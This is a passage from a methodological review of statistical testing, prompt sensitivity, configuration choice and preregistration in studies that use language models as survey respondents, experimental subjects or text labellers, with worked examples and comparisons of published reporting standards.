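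- **Swapping all of A's and B's answers to a prompt together** tests whether one model scores higher across prompts. This is usually the claim of interest.
- **Resampling the items** tests whether the difference would persist with other items.

The third can happen by accident. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the R package specr, describes a version of the joint test for data without random assignment. The software removes the estimated effect from each specification, draws rows of the dataset at random with replacement, and uses the same rows for every specification. If a researcher entered questionnaire results with one row per model and item and one column of answers per specification, the software would draw new sets of items while the prompts stayed the same. A small p value then wouldn't show that the difference extends to other prompts.

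The developers of specr long hesitated to add the joint test because its p value means little if the specifications aren't equivalent. They also warn that an early version of the test, the function boot_null(), gave p values that were too small, and they ask anyone who used it to recalculate their results.

### Simulated shoppers and a test that flips signs

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, developed a test that swaps whole prompts. They had ten Mistral and Qwen models play shoppers with a given age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Each shopper read a sentence from a customer who wanted to buy sneakers or boots, and answered yes or no when asked if the product interested them too. The customer's sentence had 50 paraphrases for sneakers and 25 for boots.

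To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves describe the same product, so there is no preference to find. They used two standard tests for paired data, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treat each shopper as an independent observation. At a nominal 5% level, these tests found a preference in more than 80% of cases in the worst settings. With 50 shoppers and five or ten paraphrases per half, the sign test found a preference in 31% to 72% of cases for every model except the smallest Qwen model, which always answered yes.

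The standard tests fail because the shoppers are not independent. A paraphrase that makes one shopper more interested tends to make the others more interested too. In the nine models that gave varied answers, between 9% and 48% of the variance in paraphrase effects was shared by all the shoppers. Adding shoppers therefore makes the false preference look more certain.

The test by Helm and Priebe has four steps:

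1. For each paraphrase, average the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and runs.
2. Average these differences over the paraphrases.
3. Reverse the sign of a random selection of the differences and average them again. Repeat this many times.
4. Take as the p value the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the same nine models, this test found a false preference in 1% to 8% of cases.

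The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing than its data. Its formal model assumes the same wording effects for both messages, so they would cancel when one message's results are subtracted from the other's, leaving little error in the standard tests. In the experiment, the effects didn't cancel because the two halves contained different paraphrases.

### The sign-flip test for models A and B

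The same test can compare two models, using the difference between their trait scores on each prompt. If neither model scores higher in general, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign.

The eight differences in the invented example are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their sum is 2.0 and their mean is 0.25. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns, so a computer can check them all instead of drawing some at random.

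The sum would be 2.8 if every difference were positive, and giving a difference a minus sign lowers it by twice that difference's size. The sum therefore stays at 2.0 or more only if the differences with minus signs total at most 0.4 in size. This is true of 15 of the 256 patterns, including the one with no minus signs. Their 15 mirror images give −2.0 or less, so the p value is 30/256 = 0.12. These data don't rule out that A and B score equally on average across prompts, but they don't show it either.

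### Why the eight specifications are not independent

Even a p-value of 0.12 is probably too low, because flipping each sign separately treats the eight specifications as independent. If number labels favour A, they raise four of the differences at once, and different labels could have lowered all four.

A stricter test flips the signs of the differences together for all specifications with the same labels. The average difference is 0.5 with numbers and 0.0 with letters. Two averages have only four sign patterns, and here all four give a mean of 0.25 or −0.25, so the p value is 1. Two label sets provide almost no information about results with other labels.

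Statisticians use the same approach for repeated measurements of one person, which they call a cluster. Vesely and Andreella flip the signs of whole clusters, and apply the same flips to every specification to preserve the overlap between specifications. In most of their simulations with 20 to 40 clusters, standard mixed models (regressions that represent clusters with random effects) produced too many false positives, while their method did not. Their proof that the method is valid assumes many clusters, however. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) lists two assumptions behind this kind of test, that clusters are independent and that errors are symmetric around zero. A badly broken prompt that always favours the same model would violate the symmetry assumption.

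If there are fewer than 20 sensible sets of answer labels, the researcher can limit the claim to the label sets in the study, average over them, and flip signs by instruction, since instructions are easy to vary. The researcher can also write each prompt from scratch, so that few prompts share any part.

### Five prompts are too few

With M prompts, the exact two-sided p value can't be lower than 2/2ᴹ, because the observed signs and their exact reversal are always at least as extreme as the observed result.

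| Unrelated prompts | Sign patterns | Lowest possible p value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

A scores higher in all four specifications with the helpful-assistant prompt. This is the strongest result four prompts can give, but the p value is still 0.125. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) recommends a related method for as few as five clusters. Five are enough for a two-sided test at the 10% level, but not at 5%.

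This limit contradicts a theorem by Helm and Priebe, which states that, with enough simulated shoppers, their test will almost certainly detect a real preference with any fixed number of paraphrases, even one. With one paraphrase, flipping the sign turns a difference of 0.6 into −0.6, which is just as far from zero, so the p value is always 1 and the test never detects anything. The proof assumes that most sign patterns give a smaller average than the real one, but there are enough such patterns to reach the 5% level only with six or more paraphrases.

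Some of their results with five paraphrases per product are also hard to explain. They report that the test detected a preference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of samples, even though the exact p value can't fall below 0.0625. Drawing sign patterns at random can push a p value under 0.05 by chance, but not that often unless very few are drawn. Their software may have shuffled the paraphrases differently from how the paper describes. The results with 20 paraphrases don't have this problem, because there are more than a million sign patterns.

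### Projecting the error before running the study

A test shows whether the study had enough prompts only after the researcher has run it. The framework by Messing projects the error of a planned study from a small pilot. It uses variance components like those in the section on model rankings, and adds the items as another source of error. For one model at one temperature, the formula simplifies to

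error variance = item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(N × V) + repeat/(N × V × r)

Each word stands for a variance, N is the number of items, V the number of prompts and r the number of runs of each. Only adding prompts, not items or runs, reduces the prompt term. For a difference between two models, the two models' interaction variances replace the prompt variance. If the claim is only about one questionnaire, the item term drops out because every run includes all of that questionnaire's items.

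Messing compared the projected errors with naive ones, which ignore these sources of error. In tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide. Larger samples made the problem worse. In a simulation with chatbot comparisons, naive 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around the result of a single configuration.

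Most of this error came from sources other than prompt wording. The safety ratings came from three language models acting as judges, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, but another 12.4% came from wording that affected some judges more than others. A researcher who looked only at the average effect of wording would therefore have missed most of its influence. On the MMLU knowledge test, all effects involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%.

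In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They made changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to eight benchmarks, which accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. They ran each prompt only once, so the variance figure includes random variation and is an upper bound.

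The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Romanou and colleagues measure variance in single answers, while Messing measures variance in an average over many questions, where independent changes in single answers mostly cancel out. A trait score lies between these cases. In the Big Five Inventory, it averages about eight to ten items, compared with 200 questions in Messing's MMLU test, so prompt effects on single items will cancel out less.

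### How many prompts, and how many runs of each?

The table shows the projected standard error of the difference between two models when each model completes the questionnaire 40 times. It uses the same invented variances as before.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.12 |

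If a run costs the same under a new prompt as under an old one, using a new prompt improves precision at least as much as repeating an old one. The advantage is small if models react to prompts in much the same way. New prompts also take time to write and check, so 20 prompts with two runs each may be a better use of a researcher's time than 40 prompts with one run each.

Helm and Priebe similarly found that adding paraphrases helped more than adding runs. With 50 shoppers and the same total number of answers, the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model's preference was detectable in 49% of samples with five paraphrases and 20 runs each, and in all samples with 20 paraphrases and five runs each. The exact size of this improvement is uncertain because of the minimum p value for five paraphrases, but in their simulations, too, adding paraphrases helped more than adding shoppers or runs. No way of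 dividing the answers helped with the three smallest Qwen models, which said yes almost every time.

The number of prompts a study needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it should detect. The eight differences between A and B suggest a standard deviation of about 0.37 across further prompts. If that is right and the prompts are unrelated, a study needs roughly this many for an 80% chance of a p value below 0.05:

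- 7 prompts if the true difference is 0.5 points
- 20 prompts if it is 0.25 points
- 110 prompts if it is 0.1 points

In a real study, the standard deviation has to come from a pilot. Messing recommends a crossed pilot, in which every model answers every prompt. For a questionnaire, ten prompts with two or three runs each would be a reasonable start. The largest variance component then determines what to add. If the prompt terms are largest, the researcher should add prompts before repeat runs. In Messing's MMLU test, the questions contributed the most variance, so the best plan was to add questions first and prompts only when the questions ran out. A standard personality questionnaire has a fixed set of questions, so prompts are usually the next thing to add.

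A pilot of ten prompts gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the differences across prompts. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the true value is at the upper end, the study would need more than three times as many prompts as the number calculated from the pilot, so it's safer to plan for more than that minimum.

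## Can choosing the configuration decide the conclusion?

The choice of configuration can often decide the conclusion, especially when the true effect is small or absent. In this section, a configuration is a specification together with the choice of model. Defensible configurations led to opposite conclusions when researchers simulated survey respondents with language models, repeated a classic psychology experiment on models, and had models label texts. No study has shown that published authors picked their configurations to get a particular result, but they could easily do so, and readers would be unlikely to notice.

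### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

In the first study of *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins tested how well models imitate 85 people who had completed two short scales. One scale measures the belief that people generally get what they deserve. The other measures the difference between people's ratings of their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

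Cummins used nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Four ran at two levels of reasoning effort and five at four temperatures, which makes 4 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 28 settings. The prompt gave either no personal details about the respondent, age and gender only, or a full demographic profile. The model answered all the items together, one scale at a time or one item at a time. Crossing these choices gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

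| What the simulation should reproduce | Benchmark | Result across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of people on just-world belief | Correlation of 1 | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking of people on gut feelings | Correlation of 1 | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distribution of just-world scores | Distance of 0.05 between halves of the human sample | Average distance of 0.19 |
| Distribution of gut-feelings scores | Distance of 0.03 between halves of the human sample | Average distance of 0.07 |
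| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 in the human sample | −0.40 to 0.78 |

A researcher could therefore report that the two attitudes are strongly related, unrelated or inversely related. Small changes altered the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a correlation of 0.24, close to the human one, with a temperature of 1, a full profile and one item at a time. The correlation fell to 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and to −0.18 at 1.5.

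Some of this variation is chance. Without personal details, a model has no basis for ranking the 85 people, so correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2 can easily arise by chance. The human benchmark is also imprecise. When Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in two, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost the same as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But chance alone would give the simulated correlations a standard deviation of only about 0.11, compared with the 0.37 observed among the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0.

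### Why no setting was best

A configuration's success on one criterion was a poor guide to its success on another, which makes it hard to pick a single most accurate configuration and keep using it. Configurations that ranked people well on just-world belief also tended to match the distribution of those scores better, but they were slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales. Most links between criteria were weak, and matching the distribution of one scale had no clear relationship with matching that of the other.

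The amount of personal detail may explain part of the conflict. Fuller profiles generally helped models rank people, but the seven configurations that most often beat the human benchmark for the correlation between scales used little or no demographic information. The best of them, GPT-5 nano with high reasoning effort, received no personal details and answered each scale in a separate request, so nothing linked a simulated person's answers on one scale to those on the other. Its success was probably luck, since a few chance matches are likely among 252 configurations.

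Cummins also chose the best configuration on half of the human sample and tested it on the other half. In the first half, that configuration gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 in the human data. In the second half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357 in the human data.

The second study reexamined a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had simulated respondents to a US election survey. They hid one of a respondent's answers, such as party identification, and asked the model to fill it in from the others. In the original work, the associations between variables in the human data had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the simulated data.

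Cummins varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the style of the prompt and the amount of information about the respondent, giving 66 configurations. Thirteen produced too little usable output, mainly because models refused to guess age, gender or race. The other 53 gave the range of 0.23 to 0.84 reported earlier, with a median of 0.58. Leaving out those three variables made all 66 usable but widened the range to between 0.01 and 0.86.

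Whether the configuration with the correlation of 0.84 improves on the original again depends on the criterion. It seems better by that correlation, but its associations differed from the human ones by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 in the original simulation. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full information about each respondent. In the first study, similar settings had done worse than about three-quarters of configurations at reproducing the correlation between scales.

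Choosing a configuration on half of the sample worked better this time, with a correlation of 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. The larger sample, 500 people instead of 85, is a likely reason. A researcher with enough human data can therefore choose a configuration for one purpose, but has little reason to expect it to work for another.

### How agreement across three models can mislead

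In Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, described earlier, the anchoring index is the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor. If raising the anchor by 100 raises the estimate by 40, the index is 0.4, a typical value for people.

Depending on which of the 2,430 specifications they used, a researcher could conclude that models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or move away from the anchor. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on which conclusion is right. Only a third of the specifications gave the model a human-like persona, so the result isn't only about simulated people.

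Testing several models doesn't by itself protect against a lucky prompt. As Vaccaro points out, a researcher could report consistent anchoring in three models from different families after running many more. Suppose each of nine models is equally likely to show the effect or not, independently of the others. Three models chosen in advance would all show it 12.5% of the time, while at least three of the nine would show it 91% of the time. If the nine were made up of three models from each of three families, the researcher could find at least one model showing the effect in every family 67% of the time.

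This kind of selection succeeds because models and prompts really do give different results, so collecting more answers from each model would not prevent it. It doesn't depend on false positives. If no model had an effect and each test had a 5% chance of finding one by accident, three or more of the nine models would appear to have one less than 1% of the time.

### Wrong conclusions from labelled texts

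Researchers also use language models to label large collections of text, then use the labels to test hypotheses. For example, they might classify sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and compare the Conservatives with Labour. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 such hypotheses across 37 labelling tasks. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task.

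The table treats the result from the human labels as correct. The middle column gives the average error rates of the individual models. The last column gives the share of relevant hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt produced the error.

| Error | How often it happened | How often it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| A significant effect where there was none | 26% to 33% | 94.4% |
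| No significant effect where there was one | 32% to 59% | 98.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 4% to 16% | 68.3% |

Baumann and colleagues combine these errors into an overall risk, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect. This risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, whereas random labels gave 53%. A researcher could therefore reach a wrong conclusion without searching for one. Some of the risk comes from models that mislabel texts under every prompt, rather than from the choice of configuration.

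The last column shows that a deliberate search could reverse an effect in about two-thirds of cases, though a typical configuration reversed it far less often. The abstract attributes the ease of manipulation to "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the figures also depend on switching between 18 models, which gives at least 90 combinations of model and prompt per task. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of producing a false effect, 90 attempts would almost always produce one. Even with only the seven best models, a false effect was possible for 69.7% of hypotheses.

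Errors were most common near the threshold of significance. If the p value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with a model's labels, the result counts as a missed effect, although the two values are nearly the same. A clear effect can remain significant whichever model supplies the labels. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on lessons designed to improve students' argumentative writing. The benefit was significant with each of the eight models used to label the essays, although its estimated size varied substantially.

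Agreement between prompts can also be misleading if they all share an error. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model estimated what share of texts opposed abortion. The estimate was 37.1% with a prompt that emphasised safety and 53.9% with one that requested step-by-step reasoning. Both were below the correct figure of 67.5%, so any average of them would also have been too low.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

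In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 models newer than those in the labelling study, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, under 11 configurations. In one task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. Presumably none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models.

In 23 of the 197 usable combinations of model and configuration, the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled no reviews as AI-generated when it saw them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it saw them in batches of ten. None of the five newest models reached 3% in any usable configuration, which suggests that this error has become less common.

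A second task gives weaker evidence. The models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half of the pairs. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, which happened in 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%). But 100 tosses of a fair coin give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. Only two combinations reached 59%, the paper's threshold for statistical significance.

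### Why the risk is greater than in human studies

Researchers can analyse existing human data in many ways at almost no cost, but to collect new data they must recruit and pay participants, obtain ethical approval and wait for the answers. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave researchers fewer choices. Vaccaro argues that behavioural experiments on models combine the freedom of human studies with the low cost of benchmarks. Researchers can try another configuration for cents and need not report it in the published paper.

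A selective search can also be much cheaper than a full multiverse. Cummins's second study called for up to 363,000 simulated answers (500 × 11 × 66), even with a sample reduced from about 2,400 people to save money. Someone who wants one convenient result can stop as soon as it appears. If a quarter of configurations give that result, a random search takes four attempts on average to find one.

Repeating the published procedure may not expose the selection. A chance result in a human study will usually disappear when another team recruits new participants, but a result that depends on a particular prompt can return every time someone runs that prompt on the same model.

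Low costs also help critics, who can test other prompts themselves. But Vaccaro replies that shared code usually contains only the final configuration, and that reviewers rarely have time to explore alternatives. The original researchers already know what they tried, so they can disclose it more easily.

### Have published authors done this?

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) coins the term "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for changing prompts until the results fit a hypothesis. The paper describes a risk but doesn't establish how common the practice is.

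Published research practices leave room for the choice of configuration to decide the conclusion. *Validating LLMs in social science* examined 27 papers from eight leading journals that used language models for measurement. In eight of the papers, the researchers had refined their prompts by informal trial and error against reference data such as human labels. This is a reasonable way to improve accuracy, and it differs from choosing whichever prompt supports a hypothesis. But only four papers reported how they extracted answers from the models' replies, so readers often can't tell which other choices the researchers had.

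The error rates in these studies do not apply directly to personality questionnaires, because a model's own traits have no human benchmark. But researchers are still free to choose the configuration. An author could have described ChatGPT as very open or as below the midpoint on openness, depending on which of the published prompts compared by Gupta's group they used.

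## What should be fixed in advance and reported?

Before collecting answers, researchers should fix the quantity of interest, the prompt variants, the rules for scoring answers and handling refusals, and how they will combine the results. Afterwards, they should report every specification, including those that failed, with the exact prompts, model versions and raw answers. Several 2026 proposals cover parts of this, but published papers still omit much of it.

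### What papers leave out

The July 2026 review *Validating LLMs in social science* counted how many of its 27 papers reported each detail of their method.

| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Model | 26 |
| Prompt | 22 |
| Temperature or other sampling settings | 11 |
| Handling of refusals and other unusable replies | 10 |
| Extraction of answers from replies | 4 |

Even the reported details were often too vague for others to repeat the study. For commercial models, many papers gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many versions. Researchers also handled refusals differently. One team discarded texts that had triggered a content filter, and another asked again until the model gave a number. If a model mostly refuses sensitive items, either choice can bias the results, and readers can't check for this unless the paper describes how refusals were handled.

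In 25 of the 27 papers, researchers used models to label or code data, and the review excluded studies of models' own behaviour. Reporting may therefore be better or worse in research on personality and values questionnaires, where the same details matter.

### Registering the plan

Vaccaro's preregistration template covers most of the missing details. Before collecting data, the researcher records the exact model identifier, the access date, the sampling settings and the full text of every prompt. For an open-weight model, the entry includes a hash that identifies the exact model file. The researcher also names the main outcome and the statistical test, and states whether refused or malformed answers will be retried, excluded, given a replacement value or treated as a separate category.

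The template also has a place for the pilot history, which covers how many prompt versions the researcher tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts before choosing one as misconduct, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have chosen that prompt for giving the expected result.

Plans can still change after a pilot if the researcher has written down the rule for changing them. For a questionnaire, the rule could be to drop a label set for all models if it produces unreadable replies to more than 10% of items in the pilot.

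Registering one prompt would leave the choice of that prompt arbitrary, so Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the whole multiverse and a rule for combining the results, such as a specification curve or a worst-case summary. They must then report every registered variant, including those with null or contrary results.

A researcher can defeat the purpose of any such plan by running the whole study in an afternoon and registering it the next day. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun, but nobody can verify it. Thomas and colleagues get around this by having the researcher develop the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards.

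They tested the idea on their two labelling tasks that had no true effect. In the peer reviews, 17 of the 23 false effects (74%) did not recur on the next model, and in the food diaries, 32 of the 44 (73%) did not. They also registered a test on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one did so again on Grok 4.20.

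These percentages should be compared with the overall rate of false effects, because most configurations produced none on any given model. On the food diaries, 27% of the successful configurations produced a false effect again on the next model, compared with 24% of all usable combinations, so picking a configuration that had worked before gave almost no advantage. On the peer reviews, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the advantage carried over to the next model.

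Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model. In a simulation based on the food diaries, a test on the next model confirmed real effects about as often as a second test on the same model.

This protocol suits general claims, such as that language models describe themselves as more agreeable than people do. It can't test a claim about models A and B, because the next model is a different respondent. The closest equivalent for such a claim is to hold back prompts instead of models. The researcher develops the procedure with one set of prompts and registers it, and then a colleague writes new prompts for the real test.

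### Standards for the finished paper

Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard because, they say, studies of simulated respondents don't disclose the six choices varied in their multiverse, which range from the model to the number of worked examples. A questionnaire study should also report the answer labels, item wording and scoring rule. Comparing results with shuffled data also helps readers see how far agreement among specifications exceeds chance. In Crainic and colleagues' analysis, 83% to 95% of specifications point in the same direction, compared with a threshold of about 49% from shuffled data.

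Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers who place models on a map of cultural values draw a confidence region around each position. They also recommend reporting the noise-to-signal ratio of every item and leaving out items with a ratio above 1. Finally, they recommend fixing the system prompts in advance and reporting at least one alternative. One alternative is a weak requirement, since two prompts can easily agree by chance.

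Leaving out noisy items is riskier. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, a typical model would lose four of its ten items under this rule, and three of the twelve models would lose over half. The models' positions would then depend on different questions and no longer be comparable. Keeping the same items for every model and printing the ratios beside them would be safer.

*A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduced *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist that also applies to studies of the models themselves. Its main items include the exact prompts, how the researchers refined them, the number of runs and how unusable output was handled. Comparing several prompts is optional, so a study can complete the main checklist and still rely on a single prompt.

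The table compares four of the proposals.

| | Vaccaro | Thomas and colleagues | Nguyen and Ahmad | *GUIDE-LLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Yes | Yes | System prompts | Yes |
| Model version | Yes | Rule for choosing a future model | No | Yes |
| Pilot history | Yes | No | No | If prompts changed |
| Unusable answers | Rule in advance | Rule in advance | No | Description afterwards |
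| Several prompts | If the study tests robustness | No | At least two | Optional |
| Reliability of scores | No | No | For each item | No |
| Raw answers | State whether shared | No | No | State whether shared |

Vaccaro's template is the best starting point for a prompt multiverse. Its main omission is score reliability, which Nguyen and Ahmad's advice covers.

### What software can and can't do

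Two Python packages automate much of the routine work. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a package that runs any questionnaire from a single configuration file, which contains the models, the prompt template, the personas and the questionnaire. The software collects repeated answers, filters out refusals, matches each reply to an answer option and exports the results. Because the file records the settings, other researchers can rerun the study without reconstructing it from a methods section.

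Researchers who use the package must choose the prompts themselves. Schelb and colleagues compared three templates on one questionnaire. Their matching rules rejected 2.0% of replies to the plainest template and 1.2% of replies to one that requested JSON, a structured data format. They then used the JSON template in all their experiments. That is a sensible way to get readable answers, but the rejection rates don't show whether the three templates lead to the same scores. A researcher could check this by writing one configuration file per template and comparing the results.

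*QSTN* is more useful for creating variants. It can change the answer labels, reverse the options, remove "don't know", add or remove a midpoint, insert typos, and paraphrase the questions. It can also present items one at a time in separate conversations, one after another in a single conversation, or all in one prompt. Researchers who don't write code can use its graphical interface.

Its developers tested it on more than 40 million answers, mainly from simulated survey respondents. Some variants had large effects. For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first.

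Generating a variant is much easier than deciding whether it belongs in the set. Removing the midpoint of a response scale means changing one setting, but it forces a model that would have answered "neutral" to choose a side, so the item is arguably a different question. Researchers also have to choose the quantity of interest, check the paraphrases and decide how much weight to give similar prompts.

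### A checklist with an example

The table applies a full checklist to models A and B, using invented entries. The researcher gives both models the 44-item Big Five Inventory with 20 separately written instructions, each combined with number labels and with letter labels.

| What to record | Entry for models A and B |
|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | A's extraversion minus B's, in English, with no persona |
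| Dimensions and variants, with reasons | 20 instructions that two people judged to have the same meaning; numbers and letters, because both are common in published studies |
| Variants tried and dropped | Labels x1 to x5, because B's replies to 30% of items were unreadable in the pilot |
| Exact text | Every instruction, item and label, in one file |
| Model version and date | Full identifiers; all runs from 2 to 4 March |
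| Repeat runs | Two per specification, at a temperature of 1 |
| Rules for scoring and refusals | One retry, then missing; average the items, then the runs, then the label sets |
| Refusals by variant | B refused 12% of items under one instruction and under 2% with every other |
| Full curve | All 40 specifications, with a grid of variants |
| Spread beside the model difference | Standard deviation of 0.37 between instructions; average difference of 0.25 |
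| Raw answers | All 7,040 first replies and any retries, in a public archive |

The researcher registers the first seven entries before the main run and adds the other four afterwards.

A paper that used only one of these instructions might report the result like this:

> Model A is more extraverted than model B (4.1 versus 3.2).

With the full set, the sentence could be:

> Across 20 instructions and two label sets, model A averaged 3.75 for extraversion and model B averaged 3.50, a difference of 0.25 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.42). The difference varied between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.37 and ranged from −0.4 to 0.9. Model A scored higher under 15 of the 20 instructions.

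Both sentences could come from the same data, since the first reports the instruction with the largest difference. The second supports a smaller claim, that A scores somewhat higher on average over instructions like these. It also shows that a study with one instruction could easily have found the opposite. The interval is calculated as if the instructions were unrelated, and it applies only to these two label sets.

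### Is it worth the cost?

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a result without reporting the search. Vaccaro also points out that researchers now widely register reviews of existing studies, although reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing.

The runs can still be expensive. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated only one of their 30 prompts ten times, because they could not afford to do so for every prompt on the commercial models. Repeating all 30 would have required 9,000 answers for three models and ten items. The design for A and B needs 7,040 answers, despite a much longer questionnaire, because it repeats each specification only twice.

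Presenting all the items at once takes even less compute. In a test of *QSTN* with 16 questions, this reduced the input from 4,288 to 723 tokens per simulated person and roughly halved the running time. With Llama 3.3 70B, it also brought the answers of simulated groups about 8% closer to the human data than asking each question in its own conversation did. The presentation is therefore part of the specification, and a researcher shouldn't switch to a more efficient one halfway through.

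### When the model changes or disappears

Companies withdraw models and can update one without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends archiving every input and output. Others can use the archive to check the scoring and try different rules for refusals, but not to test a new prompt on a model that is no longer available. Researchers can make at least part of the study repeatable by including an open-weight model and keeping a copy of its weights.

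A model update during the study is a more immediate problem. If a researcher runs all the prompts with number labels one week and all those with letter labels the next, an update in between would look like an effect of the labels. Shao's group ran its two prompts about two months apart, so its comparison has this weakness. Running the specifications in random order within a few days mostly prevents this, and recording the time of each reply makes a sudden change easier to find.

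### Can a registered set be too narrow?

Registration stops a researcher from changing the set of specifications later, but the set can be biased from the start. A researcher could try fifty prompts in private, register the eight that favour A and truthfully report all eight. Thomas and colleagues argue of multiverse analysis in general that stable results across hand-picked specifications do not limit how large the error could be across all the others.

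An honest pilot history would reveal this, but it depends on self-report. Researchers can protect against it better by reusing instructions from other groups' papers, asking a colleague who doubts the hypothesis to write some, or drawing combinations at random from a larger list with a registered random seed. If the configuration files are public, critics can also add variants and rerun the analysis while the model is still available.

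Another trick is to register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. These measures make the trick harder, though someone could still spread their plans across different accounts or registries.

### Who will read the appendix?

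Few people will read hundreds of prompts, so a paper can print the pieces of text they were built from and one assembled example, and leave the full list in a data file. Schwager's group, for example, built the 625 prompts it used for each item and persona from just 20 pieces of text. ReproEvalCard, a reporting standard for complex AI evaluations (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026), is similarly lightweight.

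Thomas and colleagues doubt that checklists achieve much, because researchers fill them in themselves. A data file is easier to verify than a completed checklist. If the registered plan lists 40 specifications, a short program can check that the results contain all 40, that the prompts match the registered text and that the published average follows from the raw answers. A reviewer can then concentrate on the one-page list of variants and the reasons for choosing them, which no program can check.
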